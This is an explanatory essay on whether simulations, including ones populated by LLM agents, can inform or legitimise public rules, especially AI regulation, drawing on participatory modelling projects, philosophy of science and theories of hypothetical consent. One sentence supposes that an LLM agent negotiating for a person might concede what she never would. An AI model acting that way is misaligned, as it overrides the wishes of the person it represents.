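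The researchers expect the approach to work best when officials can observe a recurring event, control the options and measure the results in practical terms. Hospital staffing fits this description. They consider online misinformation and national security much harder, and many proposed AI rules concern these subjects.

### Games about who deserves help

AI FORA, an international research project on AI that helps decide who receives public services, aimed to involve not only officials but also claimants and other vulnerable people, whom it invited to "safe spaces" at Benedictine monasteries. *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) describes the project's method. Researchers map how officials currently decide claims and turn this into an agent-based model. They use the model to design a game in which players assess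 claims and propose better rules. They then run the new rules on an artificial population and train an AI on the results, so that it learns the rules people agreed on rather than the biases in past decisions.

The project studied nine countries: Spain, Estonia, Germany, Iran, India, Nigeria, Ukraine, China and the United States. The book presents models for the first five. Martha Bicket, who worked on three of them, reports that only the Spanish team completed every step. She says the models were meant to give people something concrete to discuss and were "not designed to predict real-world outcomes".

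The Spanish team worked in Catalonia, where social workers had tried out a form that rates people's self-sufficiency in 13 areas of life. The game used six attributes, such as income, housing and health, and the players shared a limited budget among applicants. Social workers using the same form often reached different decisions about identical applicants. They also relied on criteria that weren't on the form, which led to a debate about whether to change the form or the practice, a debate that a ministry would have missed if it had trained an AI on their past decisions.

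The evidence that the players' new rules were better is weak. In the Catalan chapter, Sabater, López and colleagues list the scores of 12 applicants before and after one round. Eight got worse under the original rules, and all 12 improved under the revised rules. But the applicants start with different scores in the two runs, and the game automatically improves one of an applicant's scores whenever they get help. The result therefore mostly reflects how many applicants got help, which depends on the budget as well as the rules, and the chapter doesn't give the budgets.

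In Estonia, the researchers had little access to people in the employment service, so 18 master's students who had never used the service played the game in October 2024. Three played employment consultants and 15 played jobseekers. A simple formula added up each jobseeker's points for work experience, languages, education and a driving licence. Each year of experience earned a point, and any total above 20 put a jobseeker in the top band, so 25 years in one job was enough whatever the other scores. One student objected that long service in the same position doesn't make it easy to find a new one.

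Over three rounds, the students could change the formula, but only by choosing from a list the researchers had prepared. One option let consultants subtract up to ten points for poor health. With the new scale for work experience, the top band started above ten points and the bottom band was below five, so a consultant's opinion of a jobseeker's health could move someone with 11 points from the top band to the bottom. Jobseekers with the same profile did get different results from different consultants. As the formula took in more personal details, the students argued more about their own character's needs and less about sharing help fairly.

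The German team modelled asylum applications, drawing on interviews with refugees and sessions with nine professionals who support them. Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software that analyses people's dialects to help determine where they come from. The researchers left this software out of their model because they didn't know how much it influenced decisions, so the model can't show its effect. In the simulation, the share of appeals that succeed falls from 56% to 50% when staff can handle more cases before becoming overloaded. This drop largely follows from the researchers' assumption that an overloaded administrator gives an appeal a 70% chance of success.

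The professionals did contribute something missing from the office's data. They explained that a woman who has been raped may not mention it at her hearing, and may then lose her case because her account seems incomplete. An AI trained on such records would learn from decisions made without knowledge of the rape.

### What counted as fair

These groups worried about different kinds of unfairness. The Catalan social workers wanted colleagues to read the same form in the same way. The Estonian students wanted consultants to ask further questions and overrule the formula when it missed something. Participants in Germany wanted refugees to know whether AI had influenced a decision, so that they could correct mistakes or appeal. Of the other two models, the Iranian one tests whether cash subsidies reduce income inequality, and the Indian one covers corruption and delays in distributing subsidised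 food.

Differences like these are the main reason for AI FORA's recommendation in *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness* (2025), a press release on the German science news service idw. Project coordinator Petra Ahrweiler argues there against developing one standard system for worldwide use. She wants adaptable systems that everyone affected helps to design, including vulnerable groups. The Spanish team adds that governments should keep auditing such systems after introducing them. But local agreement can't settle everything, because a system adapted to local values would treat migrants worse if most people in the region thought migrants deserved less help.

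### Negotiating the AI Act through agents

Participants can also write the instructions for agents that argue on their behalf. In *Governance in Silico*, Reshef Kera, Navon and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot in which people helped design LLM agents to negotiate disputed parts of the EU AI Act. The same team offered a workshop at SSC 2024, *AI Agents Based Simulations in Science, Technology, and Society (STS) studies*, in which agents represented different stakeholders on subjects including self-driving cars.

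Reshef Kera and colleagues focus on the prompts given to the agents. For example, a group that has to instruct an agent to represent hospital patients in a negotiation about medical AI must decide what patients want most and what they would give up for it. The group's members may find that they disagree even before the agents start negotiating. The researchers conclude that this kind of exploration can improve public consultation, and they prefer it to the "frequently overstated promises of evidence-based policy".

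For that purpose, the LLM doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour. Any deal the agents reached would be much weaker evidence because, as Ye and colleagues found, the format of a prompt can change how willing agents are to cooperate. A participant could therefore lose a negotiation because of how she formatted her prompt. Her agent might also concede something she never would, so she should at least be able to overrule it.

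### Whether taking part improves a model

Participants had very different amounts of control in these projects:

| | Who took part | Who chose the situations | Who decided what counted as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation | Five officials | Officials and researchers | Officials, with their usual 80% measure |
| Catalonia | Mainly social workers and policy officials | Researchers, based on the existing form | Researchers set the aim of maximising total well-being, and players revised the rules |
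| Estonia | 18 students | Researchers | Students, from the researchers' list |
| Germany | Refugees and nine professionals | Researchers, with professionals describing likely paths | Researchers, who treated appeals as a sign of low legitimacy |
| AI Act pilot | People invited to represent different interests | Researchers chose the Act | Participants helped decide what the agents wanted |

Supporters of participatory modelling expect it to make simulations more accurate and fairer. The case for accuracy is good where participants supply missing facts. Officials pointed out the ramps and the families, and social workers revealed criteria that their form left out. But none of these projects measured whether participation improved a forecast. Li and colleagues could have done so by comparing the real crowd, which they recorded, with the simulated versions with and without families. Participants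 can also be wrong, as the officials may have been about moving the volunteers.

A model can become more accurate without becoming fairer. The official who asked about ramps improved the model of the crowd, but the evacuation measure was still the time it takes 80% of people to get out. That leaves out the last 2,600 or so, who could include all 44 students with accessibility needs in the simulation. Suppose a new exit at the top of some steps cuts the time for 80% from 13 minutes to 10, but the crowd heading for it blocks the ramp, so the last wheelchair user gets out after 25 minutes instead of 20. The exit is a clear success by the officials' measure, but a group of wheelchair users might reject it without disputing any of the forecasts.

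### Who gets invited, and what their presence proves

All of these groups were small. One person is enough to establish a fact that others can check, such as a missing ramp, so size matters little there. It matters much more when a group chooses between values, because another 18 people might choose differently.

Organisers also decide who comes and what they may change. The German team heard from people who support refugees but not from the officials who decide their claims, a gap the researchers acknowledge. Meta's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) reports on an exercise in applying the Act's requirements. The company designed the exercise with partners in the Estonian government and Malta's digital authority. It may well have found real problems with the Act, but a company that the law would regulate helped decide how people discussed it.

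Others may also treat people's participation as approval. Ahrweiler and Gilbert describe the AI their method produces as "socially validated" and expect the process to build trust. The Estonian chapter calls its students "real-life stakeholders", although it also says that future games should include real service users and frontline staff. If the employment service adopted the students' formula, it could truthfully say that participants had agreed to every change, and a jobseeker might never learn that those participants were students choosing from a list.

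Publishing who took part, what they could not change and where they disagreed would make such a claim harder to misuse. Participants also need to be able to question the system's purpose. In the German sessions, they broadly agreed that AI could help refugees find health services and legal support. An exercise that asked only how to improve the dialect software would have missed that answer.

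## Whether a simulation can give a rule authority

A jobseeker who loses out under a new formula might agree that its designers forecast the effects correctly and still ask why she has to accept it. An accurate simulation isn't enough to justify the formula to her, because someone must also have judged those effects worth having and had the right to make that judgement on her behalf.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

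In the invented example of two duties to label AI-generated text, the broad duty would prevent 40,000 more deceptions a year than the narrow one. It would also cost publishers €30 million more and lead to 8,000 more false accusations against human writers. The argument for adopting it goes:

1. The broad duty would have these effects.
2. On balance, these effects are better than those of the narrow duty.
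3. The government should adopt whichever duty has the better effects.

A simulation can support only the first premise. The second and third are value judgements. Someone who thinks the state should not tell novelists what to print on their books will reject the third whatever the effects are. David Hume made the general point in the 18th century that statements about what is the case cannot, on their own, establish what people ought to do.

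A government can overcome this problem by stating the missing premises openly. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) suggests that scientists put value judgements into an "if" clause. The modellers could report that the broad duty is preferable if preventing a deception is worth more than €750 and false accusations are given no weight. They would not be endorsing either condition, and the legislature could debate both.

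It is riskier to let legislators vote on the values and then have a program choose the rule. Take three legislators with these views:

| | Value of preventing a deception | Harm of a false accusation | Net advantage of the broad duty | Preferred duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator A | €1,000 | €0 | €10 million | Broad |
| Legislator B | €1,000 | €2,000 | −€6 million | Narrow |
| Legislator C | €500 | €0 | −€10 million | Narrow |
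| **Majority on each value** | **€1,000** | **€0** | **€10 million** | **Broad** |

A and B outvote C on the value for deceptions, and A and C outvote B on the value for accusations. With those values, the program selects the broad duty, which two of the three legislators oppose, so they still need to vote on the rule itself.

They may also change their values when they see the results. Legislator A might find 8,000 more false accusations unacceptable and decide that €0 was wrong. This is a respectable way to reason about ethics, though it can also look like adjusting the inputs to get a preferred answer. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes how John Rawls wanted people to move back and forth between general principles and their convictions about particular cases, revising either until the two fit. A simulation can help by showing what a principle would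 commit them to, as long as they say what they changed and why.

### Value judgements inside the forecast

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter the first premise, which has so far looked purely factual. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but the evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

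The reasoning can be put as a formula. If wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm F and wrongly rejecting it does harm M, accepting it does less harm on average when its probability is above

F / (F + M)

Suppose a team concludes from a simulation that there is a 90% chance a labelling duty will not cause a surge in false accusations. If missing a real surge is four times as bad as a false alarm, the team needs to be at least 80% confident to report that no surge will occur, so it should report that. If missing a surge is 20 times as bad, the team needs to be about 95% confident, so it should not. Writers and publishers would probably disagree about how much worse a missed surge is.

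Betz notices a gap in Rudner's argument. A choice that the evidence leaves open need not express any value, because a scientist could settle it by rolling a die. But Betz also sets out a stronger version of the argument, from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A wrong finding about whether dioxins cause cancer could expose the public to a poison or shut down useful businesses, so she argues that a scientist would be irresponsible to settle the question without considering those harms.

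Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the 90% probability and let policymakers choose the threshold. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Betz thinks scientists can make the remaining risk of error negligible by hedging. They can give a range, show results from several models, or say only that something is possible. He cites the UN's climate science panel as an example.

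Hedging greatly weakens Rudner's argument, but it also makes findings less useful. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, report that estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate in future vary more than fivefold once the analysis includes all the main uncertainties. A team that hedged its labelling forecast until nobody could fault it might conclude that the duty would prevent between 0 and 60% of deceptions. That could be true, but it wouldn't help a minister decide whether the duty is worth imposing. Modellers have to stop hedging somewhere, and where they stop depends partly on which errors they think matter. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but concludes that people who advise policymakers can't avoid such judgements in practice. Hedges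 can also get lost before findings reach the public, as they did in the Covid-19 Inquiry's summary.

Eric Winsberg, a philosopher who studies computer simulation, thinks large climate models make the problem worse. Over decades, many scientists have made thousands of choices about what to simplify and which data to match most closely. Often no option was best in every respect, so the choice reflected what somebody considered important. Scientists built later choices around earlier ones, and now nobody can work out how all of them affect a forecast, or correct for their effect. Parker argues in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited* that Winsberg exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty, but concedes that this doesn't wholly defeat his conclusion.

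Winsberg's argument applies better to simulations with LLM agents than to climate models. Climate scientists can at least read their own code and replace a part they distrust. A team using a commercial LLM did not choose its training data or the behaviour its developer rewarded, and usually can't find out what they were. The team can repeat the simulation with other LLMs and report how much the results vary, but those LLMs may share the same bias.

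Betz defends value-free science on the democratic ground that elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. In *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, Hicks (2023) discusses a related warning from the philosophers Holman and Wilholt that anyone who wants to discard the ideal should first understand what purpose it served. If modellers can't keep values out of their forecasts, something else has to stop them from setting society's goals.

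### What simulated consent is worth

A rule might get its authority from the approval of the people who will live under it. If 62% of simulated citizens back the labelling duty, ministers might say that the public would consent to it. The survey evidence is a reason to doubt such a figure when the question is new, but the claim has a problem even if the figure is accurate.

Rawls proposed the best-known theory of justice based on an imagined agreement. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. He argued that they would choose equal liberties and allow inequalities only where these benefit the worst off. Dworkin accepts for the sake of argument that they would choose these principles, but asks why that should matter to real people who never agreed to them. A hypothetical contract, he writes, "is no contract at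 all", whereas a real contract gives someone a reason to comply even if they misjudged their own interests when they signed it.

In one of his examples, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Telling him that he would have agreed to abandon it if asked before the game is only a way of saying that abandoning it is fair. If he can show that it isn't fair, his imagined agreement adds nothing. By the same reasoning, a ministry whose simulated citizens approve of a rule should explain what is good about the rule.

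It also matters why people would agree to a rule. A poker player might have accepted any condition because he badly wanted to play. Welfare claimants might likewise agree to let AI decide their claims because they need the money this week. A simulation could correctly predict their agreement without showing that the arrangement is fair.

Dworkin gives hypothetical consent some weight in one case. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think that he would agree to a blood transfusion. That helps to justify the transfusion because the man can't answer and it is what he would want at that moment. This is the best case for simulated consent, and it might apply to an emergency that leaves officials only an hour to act. A ministry planning a labelling law has months, so it can ask the public directly.

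The doctor's evidence also concerns the one person who will receive the blood. A predicted majority of 62% is no evidence that the other 38% consent. In a real vote, the losing side has a reason to comply because its members could try to persuade the others, had their votes counted, and can try again later. Predicting the result, even correctly, doesn't give them any of these opportunities.

Rawls thought an imagined choice should matter because people already accept the conditions he built into it, or would accept them after reflection. One condition is that the choosers don't know their own talents, so they can't design rules to favour them. The imagined choice is then a way of working out what fairness requires. Many philosophers still argue like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes theories in which a society's arrangements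 are legitimate because better-informed or more impartial versions of its real members would agree to them. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin's own theory of justice uses hypothetical reasoning too.

Rawls's defence doesn't apply to an ordinary poll of simulated citizens, because they answer with the interests and prejudices that his conditions remove. A modeller could instruct LLM agents to ignore their position in society and then debate a rule. The debate might produce a good new argument, but real people would still have to judge it.

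### Simulating what people would want if they were wiser

Yudkowsky (2004) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposes that programmers building an AI far more intelligent than people should give it the goal of working out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and acting on the wishes that people would then share.

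In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Harder cases require predicting how Fred would change after years of learning and reflection. Yudkowsky calls it "distance" when the result would be hard to explain to the present Fred, "spread" when it is unpredictable, and "muddle" when Fred's wishes contradict each other. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and that it should stop safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict.

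One of Dworkin's objections doesn't apply to this proposal. He imagines an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, and denies that a court could force the sale on Wednesday. On Monday the owner knew too little, whereas the extrapolated Fred knows more than the real one, and a better-informed choice can be good evidence of what someone wants.

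But Fred can open box B and see the diamond. If a simulation predicts that a wiser Fred would give up private property, the real Fred has no similar way to check. Yudkowsky accepts this limit when one person interprets another's wishes. He writes that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests. He thinks a superintelligent AI calls for different precautions. A ministry that used an LLM to simulate wiser citizens would be in the politician's position, because officials would choose the simulation and interpret its output.

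The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the program would be extremely hard to build, and people's values might never converge. Yudkowsky also concedes that the programmers' starting definition could affect the result, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans in 1800. A judge with a veto might therefore block real moral progress, but without a judge, no living person would have agreed to the outcome.

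Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete in its own text, and he intended its procedure only as a first step that humanity could use to choose a better procedure. The essay is still the clearest example of how far simulated consent can differ from anything a real person has agreed to.

### Who answers for the result

A simulation can change who makes a decision even when nobody claims that it represents the public's consent. Luo and colleagues argue that simulation can turn a political question about what people owe each other into a technical one. Legislators who don't understand a model well enough to question it have to defer to it. Authority then moves from elected policymakers to the modelling team and whoever commissioned the work. If the rule does harm, the developer, the commissioning body and the minister can all blame one another.

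This danger doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. In the labelling example, a modeller who leaves false accusations out of the score has settled an argument that legislators B and A would otherwise have had in public. Luo and colleagues propose three conditions for using large simulations with LLM agents in policy:

- **Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral.** Modellers should test them against what members of those groups report, and state which differences within a group the model can't represent. Old records are a poor standard because discriminatory policies helped to produce them.
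- **Don't simulate people without their participation.** Letting them comment on finished results is not enough.
- **Don't simulate without accountability.** The official record should name who made each important choice. Whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation, and people it affects need a formal way to challenge it.

The third condition also has a legal purpose. American law offers remedies for some policies that disproportionately harm protected groups, but a claimant has to trace the harm to a decision by someone identifiable. That is very difficult when nobody recorded the simulation's design choices.

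One of their requirements, that a model counts as having failed if its output differs from what a community reports, goes too far. People know a great deal about their own lives, but they can be wrong about how many others share their experience, and members of a community often disagree. A difference is a good reason to investigate before using the model, but it doesn't show whether the model or the community is wrong.

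When modellers can't meet the conditions for a marginalised group, Luo and colleagues would limit the simulation to other people and state this prominently in the policy record. This prevents false claims about the group, but it could lead officials to overlook the group altogether. The safeguard works only if someone finds out in another way how the policy would affect the people left out.

Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish "development and deployment reports" on who built a simulation, whom they consulted, how they tested it, and who should interpret the results. Developers would keep updating these reports with the successes and failures of each use, so a legislator could find out whether a model had already failed somewhere else.

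An accurate model can be more dangerous than a poor one, so better validation would not solve every problem. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulation of immigrants' behaviour, which could help officials design better housing and health services or find the most effective way to deport people. Similarly, a simulation of how developers get around an AI rule could help regulators close loopholes or help developers find them. Publishing everything is therefore not always wise. The team behind such a simulation could publish its assumptions and test results, and let independent reviewers examine the most sensitive parts in private.

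### Compared with a minister's own judgement

All these objections would be too strong if they also ruled out every other way of choosing a rule. When people who rely on unwritten models in their heads ask Epstein whether he can validate his model, he answers, "Can you validate yours?" A minister who rejects a simulation of the labelling duty still has to guess how readers will respond.

Epstein thinks models can make unavoidable judgements more considered by revealing trade-offs and uncertainties, but he doesn't claim that they replace judgement. He also values models that explain without predicting, such as plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but can't predict when the next one will strike. He sees something democratic in the habit of relying on evidence, because it lets "the lowliest peasant" challenge a ruler.

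He is right that unaided judgement is the fair comparison, but a written model can still do worse. Saltelli and colleagues describe a US model of the risks of burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Regulators wanted a prediction of safety over a million years, and the model had 286 sub-models with thousands of parameters. Yet the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. That uncertainty made the rest of the detail irrelevant, and an official without a model would at least have known that she was guessing.

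Researchers can test whether a simulation improves decisions. They could give two groups of officials the same background facts, give only one group the simulation, ask both to forecast the effects of a new rule, and compare the forecasts with what happens. People came to trust weather models in much the same way, through millions of forecasts they could check.

Epstein's defence also depends on the model's assumptions being laid out for others to examine. With LLM agents, others can examine only the prompts. Outsiders can still change one assumption and rerun the simulation, which they cannot do with a minister's intuition, but only while the company keeps the LLM available.

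If the simulation did forecast better than ministers, they would have a strong reason to consult it, and a minister who ignored it should have to explain why. But forecasting better would not give the simulation a right to decide. Elected officials have that right, even when they forecast badly, because voters chose them and can remove them.

### Which conditions a simulation of AI rules could meet now

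Saltelli and colleagues wrote their manifesto in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when politicians were presenting their policies as dictated by science. They ask modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about the values in their choices, consider how publishing a number will affect the debate, and admit what they don't know. For example, they object to the figure of 510,000 British deaths in Imperial's Report 9 because it looked so precise, even though varying just one parameter gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

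The manifesto is mainly about honesty. It asks modellers to involve the people concerned, but it doesn't give them a formal right to object, as Luo and colleagues would. A simulation of AI rules could already meet many of the combined conditions:

| Condition | Who proposes it | Could a simulation of AI rules meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| State the value judgements | Rudner, Saltelli and colleagues | Yes for the modellers' own, but not for those in a commercial LLM |
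| Vary all uncertain assumptions together | Saltelli and colleagues | Partly, because modellers can't vary how a commercial LLM was trained |
| Say what the model can't answer | Saltelli and colleagues, Luo and colleagues | Yes |
| Validate the model again for each new use | Saltelli and colleagues | Rarely, because most AI rules have little or no record of effects |
| Have someone independent do the validation | Luo and colleagues | Yes, but they would have the same lack of data |
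| Involve the people affected from the start | Luo and colleagues | Yes, where organisers can identify and reach them |
| Record who made each choice, and report later uses | Luo and colleagues | Yes, except for choices inside a commercial LLM |
| Provide a formal way to challenge the results | Luo and colleagues | Yes, if a government creates one |

Most of the conditions that a simulation could meet cost little. For example, using simulated judges to search for AI policies 100 times, with different assumptions each time, would cost between $6,000 and $18,000, a small sum for a government considering a national law. Participation and a formal way to object would cost more and slow the decision, but neither requires new technology.

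The lack of data on what AI rules do is harder to overcome. A government can reduce it by publishing a simulation's forecast for a rule and then trying the rule on a small scale. Until it has done so, it can honestly say only that the rule did well in simulation under stated assumptions.

Using simulations to decide AI rules raises a particular difficulty, because the company whose choices shaped a commercial LLM may be one that the rule would regulate. Luo and colleagues would not let a party that commissions a simulation control its validation if that party has an interest in the result. The same reasoning applies to a company that supplies the simulated citizens for a law on its own products. A ministry could run the simulation on several companies' LLMs, including one whose weights anyone can download, and publish every result. If the recommended rule changed with the supplier, legislators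 would know not to rely on it.
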